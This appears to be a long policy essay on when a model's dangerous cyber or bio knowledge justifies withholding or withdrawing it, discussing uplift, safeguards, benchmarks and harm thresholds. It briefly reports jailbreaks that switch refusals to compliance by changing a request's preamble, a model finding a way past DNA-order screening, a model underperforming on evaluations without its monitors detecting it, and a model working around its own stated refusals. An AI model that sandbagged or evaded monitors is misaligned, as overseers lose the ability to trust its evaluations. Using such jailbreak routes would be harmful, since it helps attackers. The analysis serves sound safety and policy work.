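# When a Model's Dangerous Knowledge Justifies Restricting It

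## The question, and the argument it turns on

AI developers and governments sometimes withhold, limit or withdraw an AI model because of what it could help someone do. This decision is hard because the same ability usually serves both honest and dishonest people. For example, a model that can find a flaw in a bank's payment software gives the same answer to an engineer who will fix the flaw and a thief who will exploit it.

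Banks already see both the defensive value of such a model and the threat it poses. ARY News' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* reports that large US lenders hurried to fix scores of weaknesses flagged by Claude Mythos, a model from the US developer Anthropic, and shared what they learned with smaller banks that had no access to it. In *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech and former White House adviser, says banks should be scanning their own systems with the best AI available. But officials in the United States, Canada and Britain had met leading bankers to discuss the threat from the same model, according to The Star's *Analysis-AI-boosted hacks with Anthropic's Mythos could have dire consequences for banks* (2026).

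Knowledge that is useful both for legitimate work and for causing harm is called dual use. A developer cannot easily separate the two uses by asking people why they want an answer. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that a request to scan private code for common security flaws may come from a defender or may be the first step of a break-in. They also asked three leading models to search a company's cloud storage for passwords, download them, and wipe the activity logs. All three refused when the request had one preamble and complied when it had another, so a thief who knows this will use the second. It also doesn't seem possible to make a model better only at repair. Anthropic found that the improvements that made Mythos Preview, an early version of the model, better at patching flaws also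 made it better at exploiting them.

So a measure that keeps the model from thieves will usually keep it from some engineers too, and someone has to decide when that is worth it. Such decisions were common in 2026. In June a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for less than three weeks. In September Google kept its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At the end of November Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

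### The basic terms

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer or a piece of code. Its developers train it on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), they expose the program to billions or trillions of examples, and when it makes mistakes, the training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections between its internal units. The numbers that record those strengths, called weights, make up the model, and whoever holds them can run and alter it.

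A model does not store its knowledge as a list of facts, so an engineer cannot simply delete the entry on bank software. Anthropic did not set out to train Mythos Preview to break into programs, and attributes that skill to general gains in coding, reasoning and working unaided. Making a model better at ordinary work can therefore also give it dangerous knowledge, meaning information or skill it can supply that would materially help someone cause grave harm.

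Many developers keep a model's weights on computers they control and let the public send it questions over the internet. They can then monitor how people use it, and can change it or switch it off. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, so outside researchers can examine it directly, and an organization with sensitive records can run it on its own premises. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that although a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, nobody can undo the release.

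Safeguards are everything a developer trains into a model or places around it to stop harmful use. The developer may train the model to decline certain requests. It may also add a classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. Because classifiers make mistakes, a developer can set one to block some probably harmless requests so that it misses fewer harmful ones. Those probably harmless requests make up the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch and expected the extra refusals to annoy users.

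A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks unlock one narrow behaviour, perhaps a harmless one within the safety margin, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely immune to jailbreaks. A November 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts. That figure is a year old and covers safeguards in general, so it is a poor guide to how any particular model would fare now.

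A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Outsiders get much of what they know about a new model from this report.

### Three meanings of "restricting a model"

People who argue about restricting a model may have quite different measures in mind.

A developer can change what the model knows. Bengio and colleagues note, for example, that developers can remove dangerous knowledge from the training data before training. If this works, the model lacks that knowledge no matter who uses it, whether that is someone who later gets hold of the weights or the engineer at the bank.

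Alternatively, the developer can leave the knowledge in the model and restrict what it says, using trained refusals or classifiers. Restricted questions can also go to another model. The economist Tyler Cowen, who sits on an Anthropic advisory board, wrote in The Free Press that Fable 5 passed biology questions to Claude Opus 4.8, a less powerful model. Jailbreaks are a particular threat to this kind of restriction, because a prompt cannot extract what a model never learned or help someone who has no access to the model.

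The remaining option is to restrict access. The developer can withhold a model before release, or use staged access, giving the model first, or only, to vetted users. Withdrawal means taking a model away from its users after release. It deserves a separate name because people may by then depend on the model, and taking it away would harm them in a way that withholding it would not have.

Anthropic combined these measures in June 2026, when it released one underlying model under two names. It released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence, with fewer safeguards. A claim that "the model" is too dangerous for the public could be true of Mythos 5 and false of Fable 5, even though both have learned the same things. Anyone arguing for restriction therefore has to specify which measure they are defending.

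### The case for restriction, in five premises

The case for a given restriction depends on five claims. In these claims, an "item" may be a fact, a method or a working piece of code.

1. The model can supply the dangerous item.
2. The item could help cause harm at national scale.
3. The model adds something to what people can already get.
4. The restriction would keep the item from those who would misuse it, for long enough to matter.
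5. The restriction costs less than the harm it prevents.

If any one of them is false, the argument fails, however strong the others are.

The first premise is that the model can supply the item at all. In one set of tests, Anthropic ran several models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into bodies of software and graded how badly each model could break the program. The older Opus 4.6 mostly caused low-grade crashes, and its most severe result was a single crash at the third tier. Mythos Preview reached the fifth tier, full control of the program, on ten fully patched targets. On those results, a proposal to restrict Opus 4.6 because it could seize control of patched software would have failed on this premise. But the models had only one try per target, and a determined user will try many times. Elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do, therefore has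 a large effect on whether the premise looks true.

National-scale harm is harm large enough to be a disaster for a country, measured by deaths, cost or loss of essential services. Suppose the model finds a flaw in one shop's loyalty scheme, and a thief uses it to steal points. That is a crime, but it doesn't justify keeping a general-purpose model from a whole population. A similar flaw in banking software could do far more harm. Naresh Raheja, a consultant who once worked for a US bank regulator, told The Star that many banks use the same vendors and products, so one weakness may exist in many places at once. Smaller harms still matter, and a light, narrow measure, such as refusing a single type of request, might be worth taking against them. But a measure as heavy as withdrawing a model from everyone needs harm on a national scale to justify it.

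A model's contribution should be measured as uplift, which is the increase in someone's chance of causing harm, or in the size of the harm, compared with what they could do without the model. The baseline for that comparison includes the tools, texts, people and other models already available. If the thief can find the same flaw with a free model he downloaded last year, taking away the new one leaves him as able as before. Linder and colleagues similarly observe that a model's help with technically simple requests may go little beyond what an internet search would turn up. Anthropic raised this objection to the June withdrawal, reporting that every model it tested, including some much weaker than Fable 5, could reproduce the one attack demonstration at issue. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but a comparison with other models is at least the right kind of evidence for judging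 uplift.

The fourth premise fails most plainly for open-weight models. If a developer posts a model's weights, learns a month later that the model can write working attacks on payment systems, and takes the download page down, everyone who downloaded the weights still has them and can pass them on. Tse and colleagues add that the developer can no longer see how people use such a model, and that malicious users can remove its safeguards through further training. They concede that running and modifying the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which for now concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors.

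By contrast, a restriction on a closed model may work perfectly, but only for a time. In November 2025, open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. By that estimate, restricting a closed model might give people some months before a comparable one is free to download. Whether that is "long enough to matter" depends on how they use the time. The delay may be very useful if the banks with early access fix their vulnerabilities and tell other banks where to look, but if nobody fixes anything, it only postpones the theft.

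Finally, a restriction can do harm by blocking defenders. Stokel-Walker reports that Mozilla's Firefox team used Mythos Preview to identify 271 vulnerabilities, which it later fixed. A restriction that shut out Mozilla along with the criminals could have left some of those flaws in the browser, where an attacker might have found them by other means. So a restriction can stop criminals from carrying out a serious attack that the model would have helped with, and still be a mistake because it allows more harm than it prevents.

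All five premises must be true of the same item, the same restriction and the same would-be attackers. If the subject shifts between premises, they can all look true without supporting the conclusion. For example, a demonstration might show the model pointing out a minor, well-known bug, and an expert might then describe a coordinated attack on the banking system, which would be a national disaster. Both statements are correct, but they concern different items, so they can't be combined to justify a restriction. The attackers must also stay the same because a measure that stops an amateur may not slow down a foreign intelligence service.

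Most of these premises are matters of degree. A model might supply a working attack one time in twenty, or shorten an expert's job from a month to a week. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) deals with this by basing limits for misuse on expected harm, roughly the chance of a harm multiplied by its size, and by varying the limit with how the developer releases the model. This seems the right way to compare the harm a restriction would prevent, which the first four premises determine, with the restriction's drawbacks, which the fifth covers. But the numbers are hard to find. The paper proposes a minimum threshold for cyberattacks but leaves large quantitative uncertainties in it. It reports that data are even scarcer for biological weapons, where a key missing input is expert estimates of uplift at each stage of an attack.

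### Whether anyone else can check

A separate question is whether anyone outside the developer and the government can find out if the five premises are true. The public may be unable to tell a justified restriction from an unjustified one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the government's June 2026 letter did not set out its specific national security concern, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. Most people could not test either account that day.

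The problem is wider than one dispute. Bengio and colleagues observe that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard and evaluate most of the advanced models, and even less about those that companies use only internally. Some of this secrecy is commercial habit and could change, but some is harder to remove because a convincing proof that a model can write a working attack on a bank may have to include the attack.

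## What it means for a model to know something dangerous

The first premise of the case for restriction is that the model can supply something dangerous. That could mean reciting a published bug report or breaking into a bank's network unsupervised. Testers look for these abilities in different ways, and a model may have one without the other.

### Five kinds of dangerous knowledge

Dangerous knowledge comes in at least five kinds, and cheesemaking can illustrate them all without helping anyone do harm.

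The simplest kind of knowledge is recall of published facts. A model that gives the right temperature for warming the milk is repeating a figure found in many textbooks, which a reader could look up in a minute.

A model can also uncover a secret by combining scattered public facts. Suppose a dairy keeps its cheese recipe secret, but a trade magazine names its supplier of bacteria, a planning application describes its cellar, and an old interview mentions how long the cheeses stay there. None of these sources reveals the recipe on its own, and nobody would think of hiding them, but a model that has read them all may be able to work out the recipe.

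Practical know-how is harder to get from books. An experienced cheesemaker can tell from the feel of the curd when to cut it, and can guess why a batch turned bitter. She learned this from many failed batches and has probably never written it down. Such know-how matters a great deal in biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) hypothesizes that laboratory skill, especially unwritten knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to create a known biological threat.

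A new finding is something nobody knew before, such as a software flaw that the program's own makers haven't noticed. The Next Web (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, found two such flaws during testing. Hindustan Times describes an example from biology, in which specialized AI models helped researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute design genomes for viruses that attack bacteria. Sixteen of the designs infected and killed the bacteria they targeted.

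A model may also have the skill to carry out a long task unaided. In the dairy, it would order the milk, run the vats, notice a batch going wrong, correct it, and deliver the cheese months later. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), Astra found unknown flaws in a security-hardened browser during expert-led tests and chained them to run commands on the underlying computer.

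The word "information" poorly describes new findings and skill at long tasks. A document can contain information, so people can withhold, leak or copy it. But before a model finds a new flaw in a program, no document contains that flaw, so nobody can put it on a list of secrets or search the training data for it. The model has only an ability to look for flaws, which will turn up different flaws in different programs. Once the model reports a flaw, the report is information, and anyone who has it can pass it on without the model.

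Skill at long tasks is even less like information, because the user need not learn anything to benefit from it. A thief could use a model to steal money without understanding how the break-in worked, and a list of every fact the model used might be useless to him. Restricting such a model is more like deciding who may hire a locksmith than deciding who may read a book about locks.

### Bostrom's information hazards

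People worried about dangerous knowledge long before today's AI models. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguished six ways information travels, each with its own hazard.

| Hazard | Source of the risk | Fit with an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific details, such as a blueprint | Good, if the model can recite the details or work them out |
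| Idea | A general idea without the details | Good, and the model may be able to fill in the details too |
| Attention | Pointing to a potent possibility, even one already public | Very good, since a user can ask which of many options is best |
| Template | An example that others imitate, such as a bad role model or a firm's way of working | Loose, though users could copy how a model organizes a task |
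| Signalling | What a message or act reveals about its sender | Poor for a model's answers, better for a developer's announcements |
| Evocation | A manner of presentation, such as vividness, that triggers harmful states of mind | Good for persuasive writing, but of little relevance to break-ins |

Attention hazard is particularly relevant because people often defend a model by pointing out that everything it says is already on the internet. Bostrom thinks ideas can do further harm even after they are public. There are countless ways to do damage, so someone who wants to do it has to search through many options, and anyone who points to the most promising ones shortens that search. A search engine shortens it a little, but a model that can compare fifty options and explain its ranking may shorten it much more.

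Restricting a model can create the same hazard. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire because an adversary may infer that the hidden information is valuable. He also notes that merely showing something is possible, as the first nuclear bomb did, can encourage others to attempt it. A developer that withholds a model but explains exactly which attack it can perform tells its competitors, and some criminals, that the attack is possible.

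In data and idea hazards, one party has information and a second party receives and uses it, much as someone would use a document. Unlike a document, a model can answer follow-up questions and adapt its advice to the user's mistakes, but the user is still learning something. When the model carries out the task itself, the user doesn't have to learn anything, and none of the six hazards describes the danger well. Bostrom's table lists "artificial intelligence hazard" separately, among risks from information technology systems.

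Bostrom also sorted information hazards by their effects. The type most relevant to the case for restriction is enemy hazard, the risk that an enemy grows stronger by obtaining information. He observed that a country can create this hazard through its own military research if spies obtain the blueprints. An AI developer whose weights leak would be in a similar position. But Bostrom did not try to settle how serious information hazards are or how they compare with the benefits of information, so calling something an information hazard does not by itself justify restricting it.

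### What the question sets measure

Developers often test for dangerous knowledge by asking the model questions. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reviewed developers' model cards and found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Such tests are useful because they allow numerical comparisons between developers and over time.

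An early public example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which cost over $200,000 to develop. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports 3,668 questions in the public set. Academics and consultants wrote the questions after working out how an attacker might use a model, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one.

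A public exam on building weapons would help people build them, so the designers asked about knowledge close to the dangerous knowledge: something an attacker would have to learn first, something at the edge of a sensitive topic, or one component of a larger whole. How well this works depends on how closely a model's grasp of the nearby knowledge matches its grasp of the dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues tested this by giving two models 122 biology questions they had removed as too sensitive to publish. Each model scored about as well on these as on the public questions, which supports the method, though only for biology and for two models that are now very old.

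Each WMDP question has four options, so guessing yields 25%. The stronger of the two models, Yi-34B, scored 76.3% on biology and 45.8% on cybersecurity. Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps a weapon requires. WMDP therefore tests recall fairly directly, but is much weaker evidence of skill at long tasks.

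SecureBio, an organization that tests models for biological risk, created the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025 to measure practical know-how. Each of the 322 questions describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and gives four to ten statements about it. A model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. SecureBio chose methods that are useful for both medicine and harm, and left out overtly hazardous material.

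OpenAI reports that 36 virology experts averaged 22.1% on the test, and that an expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. These scores are low partly because an answer counts only if every statement in the question is judged correctly. Someone who flipped a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right about one time in sixteen, and a ten-statement question about one time in a thousand.

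Models began outscoring the experts some time ago. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks such scores, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48% in *Biological weapons development*. In April 2026, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% without Codex, OpenAI's software for running the model as an agent.

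### The latest system cards

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the VCT and three other tests of laboratory knowledge. Because the model refuses some questions, the company also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Astra's score | Refusals counted as correct | Expert yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
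| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

ProtocolQA tests whether a model can find the error in a published laboratory procedure. TroubleshootingBench does something similar with 52 procedures that scientists wrote from their own practice, with the details changed so that the model could not have read them. The test of tacit knowledge has 60 multiple-choice questions that should be obscure to anyone who has not done the work. Its baseline is the most common answer among experts, while the others use an expert at about the 80th percentile.

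These results are mixed. Astra scores far above the yardstick on the VCT and below it on ProtocolQA, although both test whether someone can work out why an experiment failed. It passes the tacit-knowledge yardstick only if all its refusals are counted as correct answers, which OpenAI describes as a conservative upper bound. The company treats Astra as able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but presents this rating as a precaution and says trials with people in laboratories may change it.

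OpenAI also tested whether Astra could help an expert create something new. In one of these tests, it had to predict how small changes to a well-studied human protein would affect the protein's function. It scored 0.40 against a provisional threshold of 0.60, and it also fell below the thresholds on the other three current tests. OpenAI admits that such thresholds are difficult to set. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts for several of them, so those thresholds reflect informed judgment about what is reasonable.

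Anthropic drew a similar line, with less confidence, in its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (reposted as *Claude Fable 5*). It judged that the underlying model could help make known chemical or biological weapons but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel ones. It said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models, and it thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

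Scores from different developers may not be comparable. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) checked several system cards against a list of details a good report should include, and found that developers reported even the VCT in different ways. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro fully or partly met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any single evaluation. These reports are a year old, but readers still can't tell whether scores of 52% and 56% differ meaningfully unless they know which tools each model had and how the tester counted refusals.

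### Why a right answer is not an ability

In the VCT, an expert has already noticed the problem, described it clearly and listed the possible explanations. Someone in a laboratory has to do all of that before asking the model anything. They may leave out a crucial detail because it didn't seem important, and the model will then give an answer that is sensible but doesn't address their actual problem.

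Real projects also need many right answers. If a project depended on five questions as hard as those in the VCT, and Astra's errors were independent, Astra would get all five right only about 5% of the time (0.558⁵ ≈ 0.05). This calculation is too reassuring, since a user can try an answer, see it fail, and come back with the result. But it also leaves out the difficulty of the physical work, because a person must still get materials, handle them properly, and avoid an accident or an arrest.

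SecureBio saw this gap in GPT-5.6 Sol. The model outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, but when SecureBio's scientists worked with it directly, they found that it gave experts real help and still needed human input because its judgment was limited. In a separate test on evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, a version without trained refusals reliably found a known way past a commercial system, though SecureBio noted that a malicious person would find that method inconvenient in practice.

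Mueller and Donoughe (2026) write in *2025 in Review* that a central aim at SecureBio has been to move from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities. Question sets alone can't show whether it does, which is one reason researchers run trials with human participants.

The gap is much narrower in software, where a test can have the model carry out the attack itself. When Astra escaped the hardened browser, it attacked a real program, with no materials to buy and nothing to do by hand. Success in the test doesn't guarantee success outside it, where defenders might be monitoring the target's network. But a working break-in is much stronger evidence for the first premise than any number of correct answers about break-ins.

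### The elicitation problem

Tests can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. If a tester fails to draw out an ability, the model may lack it, or the tester may not have tried the right method. Because of this difficulty, known as the elicitation problem, it is much harder to show that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one.

A test can miss a model's ability purely by chance. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of succeeding at a task on each independent attempt. A tester who makes ten attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing only failures (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). A user who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success.

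Refusals also hide abilities. SecureBio's experts struggled to establish the full scope of GPT-5.5's knowledge because it declined so many of their virology questions. In one planning task, it stated a refusal in every run but often went on to research an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria. The ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol refused the DNA-screening task outright, so testing only that version would not have shown whether the model could do it. Testers can ask a developer for a version without trained refusals.

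A model may also fail because the tester set it up badly. The commentator thezvi makes this objection in *Claude Opus 5* to Anthropic's biology tests of that model, which failed some experiments partly because of poor work habits. He argues that a smart user would not let the model idle for eight hours of a 24-hour study, so the tests should measure what such a user could get from it.

Attackers who hold a model's weights can also train it for their purpose. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Even then it performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High level in both areas. This result is much more informative than an ordinary low score because the testers tried to do what a well-equipped attacker would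 do.

There is also some reason to worry that a model could underperform on purpose. OpenAI reports that when it pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could do badly on evaluations undetected. This isn't evidence that Astra held back on the biology tests, but it means OpenAI can't rely on its monitors to catch a model that holds back.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* describes tests at maximum reasoning effort as giving an upper bound on capabilities. The company's Astra system card calls its evaluations a lower bound, since better prompts, further training or longer runs might draw out more. The second description is safer, because a tester can turn every available setting to its maximum and still not know what someone else will manage with the same model later.

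However, a failed test still has to count as some evidence against the first premise. Otherwise, nobody could show that premise to be false, and a government could restrict any model on the ground that it might have hidden abilities. It is reasonable to give a failure more weight the closer the tester's effort came to that of the attackers in question. If a tester tries ten prompts and fails, that might be some evidence that a casual criminal would fail too, but it is very little evidence that an intelligence service would.

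Testers can also look for traces of knowledge inside the model. Li and colleagues used a training method meant to remove dangerous knowledge from models, then checked whether the knowledge was gone or just no longer appeared in the models' answers. They trained a simple detector to read the right answers from the models' internal activity, and it did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated jailbreak on one biology question and one cybersecurity question. It extracted the answers from the original model in under 50 steps, but got only gibberish from the altered one after 2,500. Two questions and one type of attack can't prove that the knowledge was gone, but these results are better evidence of its absence than a low test score.

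### When a model works it out for itself

Suppose a developer removes every text about breaking into software from a model's training data. The model still learns to program, read technical manuals, and reason about what code will do. A user then gives it payment software to check, and it works out an attack that nobody has published. This raises the question of whether the model already knew the attack before working it out.

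Real models already do something close to this. Anthropic thinks that any cyber skill in Claude Sonnet 5, like that in Mythos Preview, probably comes from general abilities. SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 a research aim and a set of samples, and asked it to propose follow-up experiments. The model's proposals largely matched a real, unpublished study. These models had presumably read a good deal about their subjects, so none is a pure example, but GPT-5.5 could hardly have memorized its plan.

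The model did not know the attack beforehand in the ordinary sense of "know", just as someone who can multiply doesn't know the product of 4,817 and 2,906 until she works it out. But she can work it out, so her not knowing it yet doesn't help anyone who wants to keep it secret from her. The first premise concerns what the model can supply, so it can be true even if the model had never stored the information.

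The difference still matters for testing and prevention. Removing texts from the training data would not have stopped this attack, and no examiner could have written a question about it, because nobody knew the answer. Examiners can only test the general ability, for instance by using problems whose answers are known but unpublished. OpenAI's three newest biology tests for Astra use unpublished laboratory results.

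How much of the work the user did also matters. If the model finds the attack within a minute for anyone who pastes in the code, it might as well have memorized it. But if it finds the attack only after a security expert has spent two weeks rejecting its bad ideas and suggesting better ones, much of the knowledge came from the expert. A thief without that expertise would probably not get the attack from the same model.

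## What counts as harm at national scale

Someone who gets a working attack from a model may use it to rob one shop or to stop a country's card payments. The second premise of the case for restriction depends on that difference. But "national scale" is vague, and lawmakers and developers have set very different thresholds for it.

### Where laws and developers draw the line

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk" and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, imposes similar duties from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires the developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how they can comply.

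Some developers' own policies bear more directly on release. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework rates a model High if it could widen existing routes to "severe harm" and Critical if it could open new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and a Critical model also needs them during development. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold covers help with novel ones. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed twelve companies' frameworks, note that new laws increasingly use these documents to hold developers to account.

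The Chinese developer DeepSeek published a risk policy in December 2026, and in October China's Commerce Ministry proposed a ban on exporting certain AI attack tools. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the ban was still a proposal on 20 November, but exporters already had to register the technologies it covers.

| Rule or policy | Deaths or injuries | Money | Target or type of danger |
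|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured in a single incident | More than $1 billion of property lost or damaged in a single incident | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without human oversight; loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | As in California | As in California |
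| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | No figure | No figure | Public health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole; the Code names weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| OpenAI's "severe harm" | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic's CB-1 | No figure, but "catastrophic" | No figure | Known chemical and biological weapons |
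| Anthropic's CB-2 | No figure, but far worse than COVID-19 | No figure | Novel chemical and biological weapons |
| DeepSeek's release levels | No figure | No figure | None; the levels compare a model with its rivals |
| Chinese draft export ban on attack tools | No figure | No figure | Critical information infrastructure, defence, core government systems |

DeepSeek sorts its models into levels by comparing them with other models, not by measuring harm. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, a Chinese news report, describes three of these levels. If a model is weaker than the best open-weight model, DeepSeek may publish its weights. If it matches or beats the best open-weight model but is below the world's frontier, DeepSeek must analyse it against the company's red lines, reduce the risks and explicitly approve the release. Before publishing its weights, DeepSeek must also test the model with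 its guardrails off and consider releasing it in stages. If a model is at the frontier, the weights stay private unless DeepSeek can show that the remaining risk is well short of the red lines.

Oddly, this means that a DeepSeek model could drop from the middle level to the lowest if a rival releases a stronger open-weight model, even though the DeepSeek model can help people do the same damage as before. Comparing a model with its rivals is a sensible rough test of uplift, but it can't show whether the damage would be national, because a model weaker than all its rivals may still help people do damage on that scale.

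The Chinese commerce ministry's proposal focuses on what attackers could target. In answers reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry says that AI tools for writing and mutating malicious code could be used against critical information infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts six AI technologies that the draft would ban from export and 17 that would need an export licence. Tools that help find software flaws would need only a licence because defenders use them too.

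The draft would also require a licence to export the core technology of very large models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists three tests, any one of which is enough: at least 10²⁶ calculations in training, at least two trillion weights, or a place in the global top ten on some public ranking. SB 53 uses the same training figure to decide which models it covers. These thresholds are easy to check, but they measure a model's size or rank, and a very large model might be useless to an attacker.

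A threshold without figures can still influence developers. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities since the ministry published its proposal. The proposal may not be the only reason, because Chinese officials also showed concern about AI in other ways during the same period.

### One incident or the sum of many

Suppose a model finds a flaw in payment software, and criminals use the flaw to commit a thousand thefts of $2 million each. They steal $2 billion in total, twice the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53. But that threshold applies to the harm from a single incident, and each theft is only 0.2% of $1 billion.

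SB 53 does not define "single incident". If one gang committed all the thefts in a weekend, the state could argue that they were one incident. That argument would be much harder to make if forty gangs committed them over three years. If people directed the thefts, the law probably wouldn't apply however a court counted them, because it covers theft only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

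The other definitions lead to different conclusions. OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, but its threshold is hundreds of billions of dollars, far above $2 billion. The EU's definition sets no minimum figure and covers harm that can spread at scale, so the thefts might well count.

A good reason to count incidents separately is that a popular model plays a small part in an enormous number of events. Adding them all up can make almost any product look like a national disaster, even word processors, which criminals have used to write a great many fraudulent letters.

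However, separate counting gives the wrong answer about the payment software. The victims lose $2 billion whether the law treats the thefts as one incident or a thousand, and a restriction that kept the flaw from the criminals would have prevented every theft. When deciding whether to restrict a model, it seems best to add up all the harm that comes from the same item of dangerous knowledge. The total would then include every theft that exploited the flaw, but not thefts by people who used the same model only to correct their spelling.

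Whether losses amount to national harm depends on how concentrated they are as well as on their total. If a thousand thefts hit the same payment network in one weekend, banks might suspend payments, and people who had lost nothing would be unable to buy food. Most of the country might never notice the same number of thefts spread over ten years and a thousand insured companies.

### Deaths, money and essential services

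California treats 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion as equally catastrophic, or $20 million per person. If OpenAI's "thousands" means 2,000 people and its "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, its ratio is $100 million per person. Probably nobody intended these ratios as the value of a life, but a company using OpenAI's figures would need a far larger financial loss than one using California's before it treated a cyberattack as seriously as a lethal attack.

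Neither line counts the loss of essential services as a harm in its own right. In May 2017, malicious software called WannaCry disrupted at least 81 of the 236 trusts that ran England's public hospitals and other health services. The UK government later put the cost at £92 million, and the health service had no reports of harm to patients. The attack was national by any ordinary standard, since it disrupted a third of the country's health trusts, but it fell far short of a catastrophe by California's figures.

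The EU Code and the Chinese draft handle such attacks better because they mention critical infrastructure. But a list of targets can also cover too much. Breaking into a water company and stealing the staff holiday calendar is an attack on critical infrastructure, even though it doesn't interrupt the water supply.

Fifty deaths is also a low figure for a large country. Around 40,000 people die on American roads each year, or more than 100 a day. New York's legislature first chose 100 deaths or serious injuries, in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025. The amended law lowered the number to 50, which brought it into line with California's but did not reflect any new discovery about disasters.

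A low figure is reasonable for these laws because writing a plan and reporting incidents is a fairly small burden for a large developer, and is worth requiring even for harms well short of a national disaster. Withdrawing a model is a much larger burden on its users and needs a higher threshold. OpenAI's figures are closer to that threshold, but they may be too high, since an attack that killed 900 people would plainly be a national disaster.

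A reasonable threshold for withdrawing a model probably falls between the two, perhaps at several hundred deaths, tens of billions of dollars in damage, or the loss of power, water, payments or hospital care across a large region for more than a few days. These numbers are rough, and others are defensible. But a government that withdraws a model should be able to name its threshold so that people can dispute it.

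### Likely harm and possible harm

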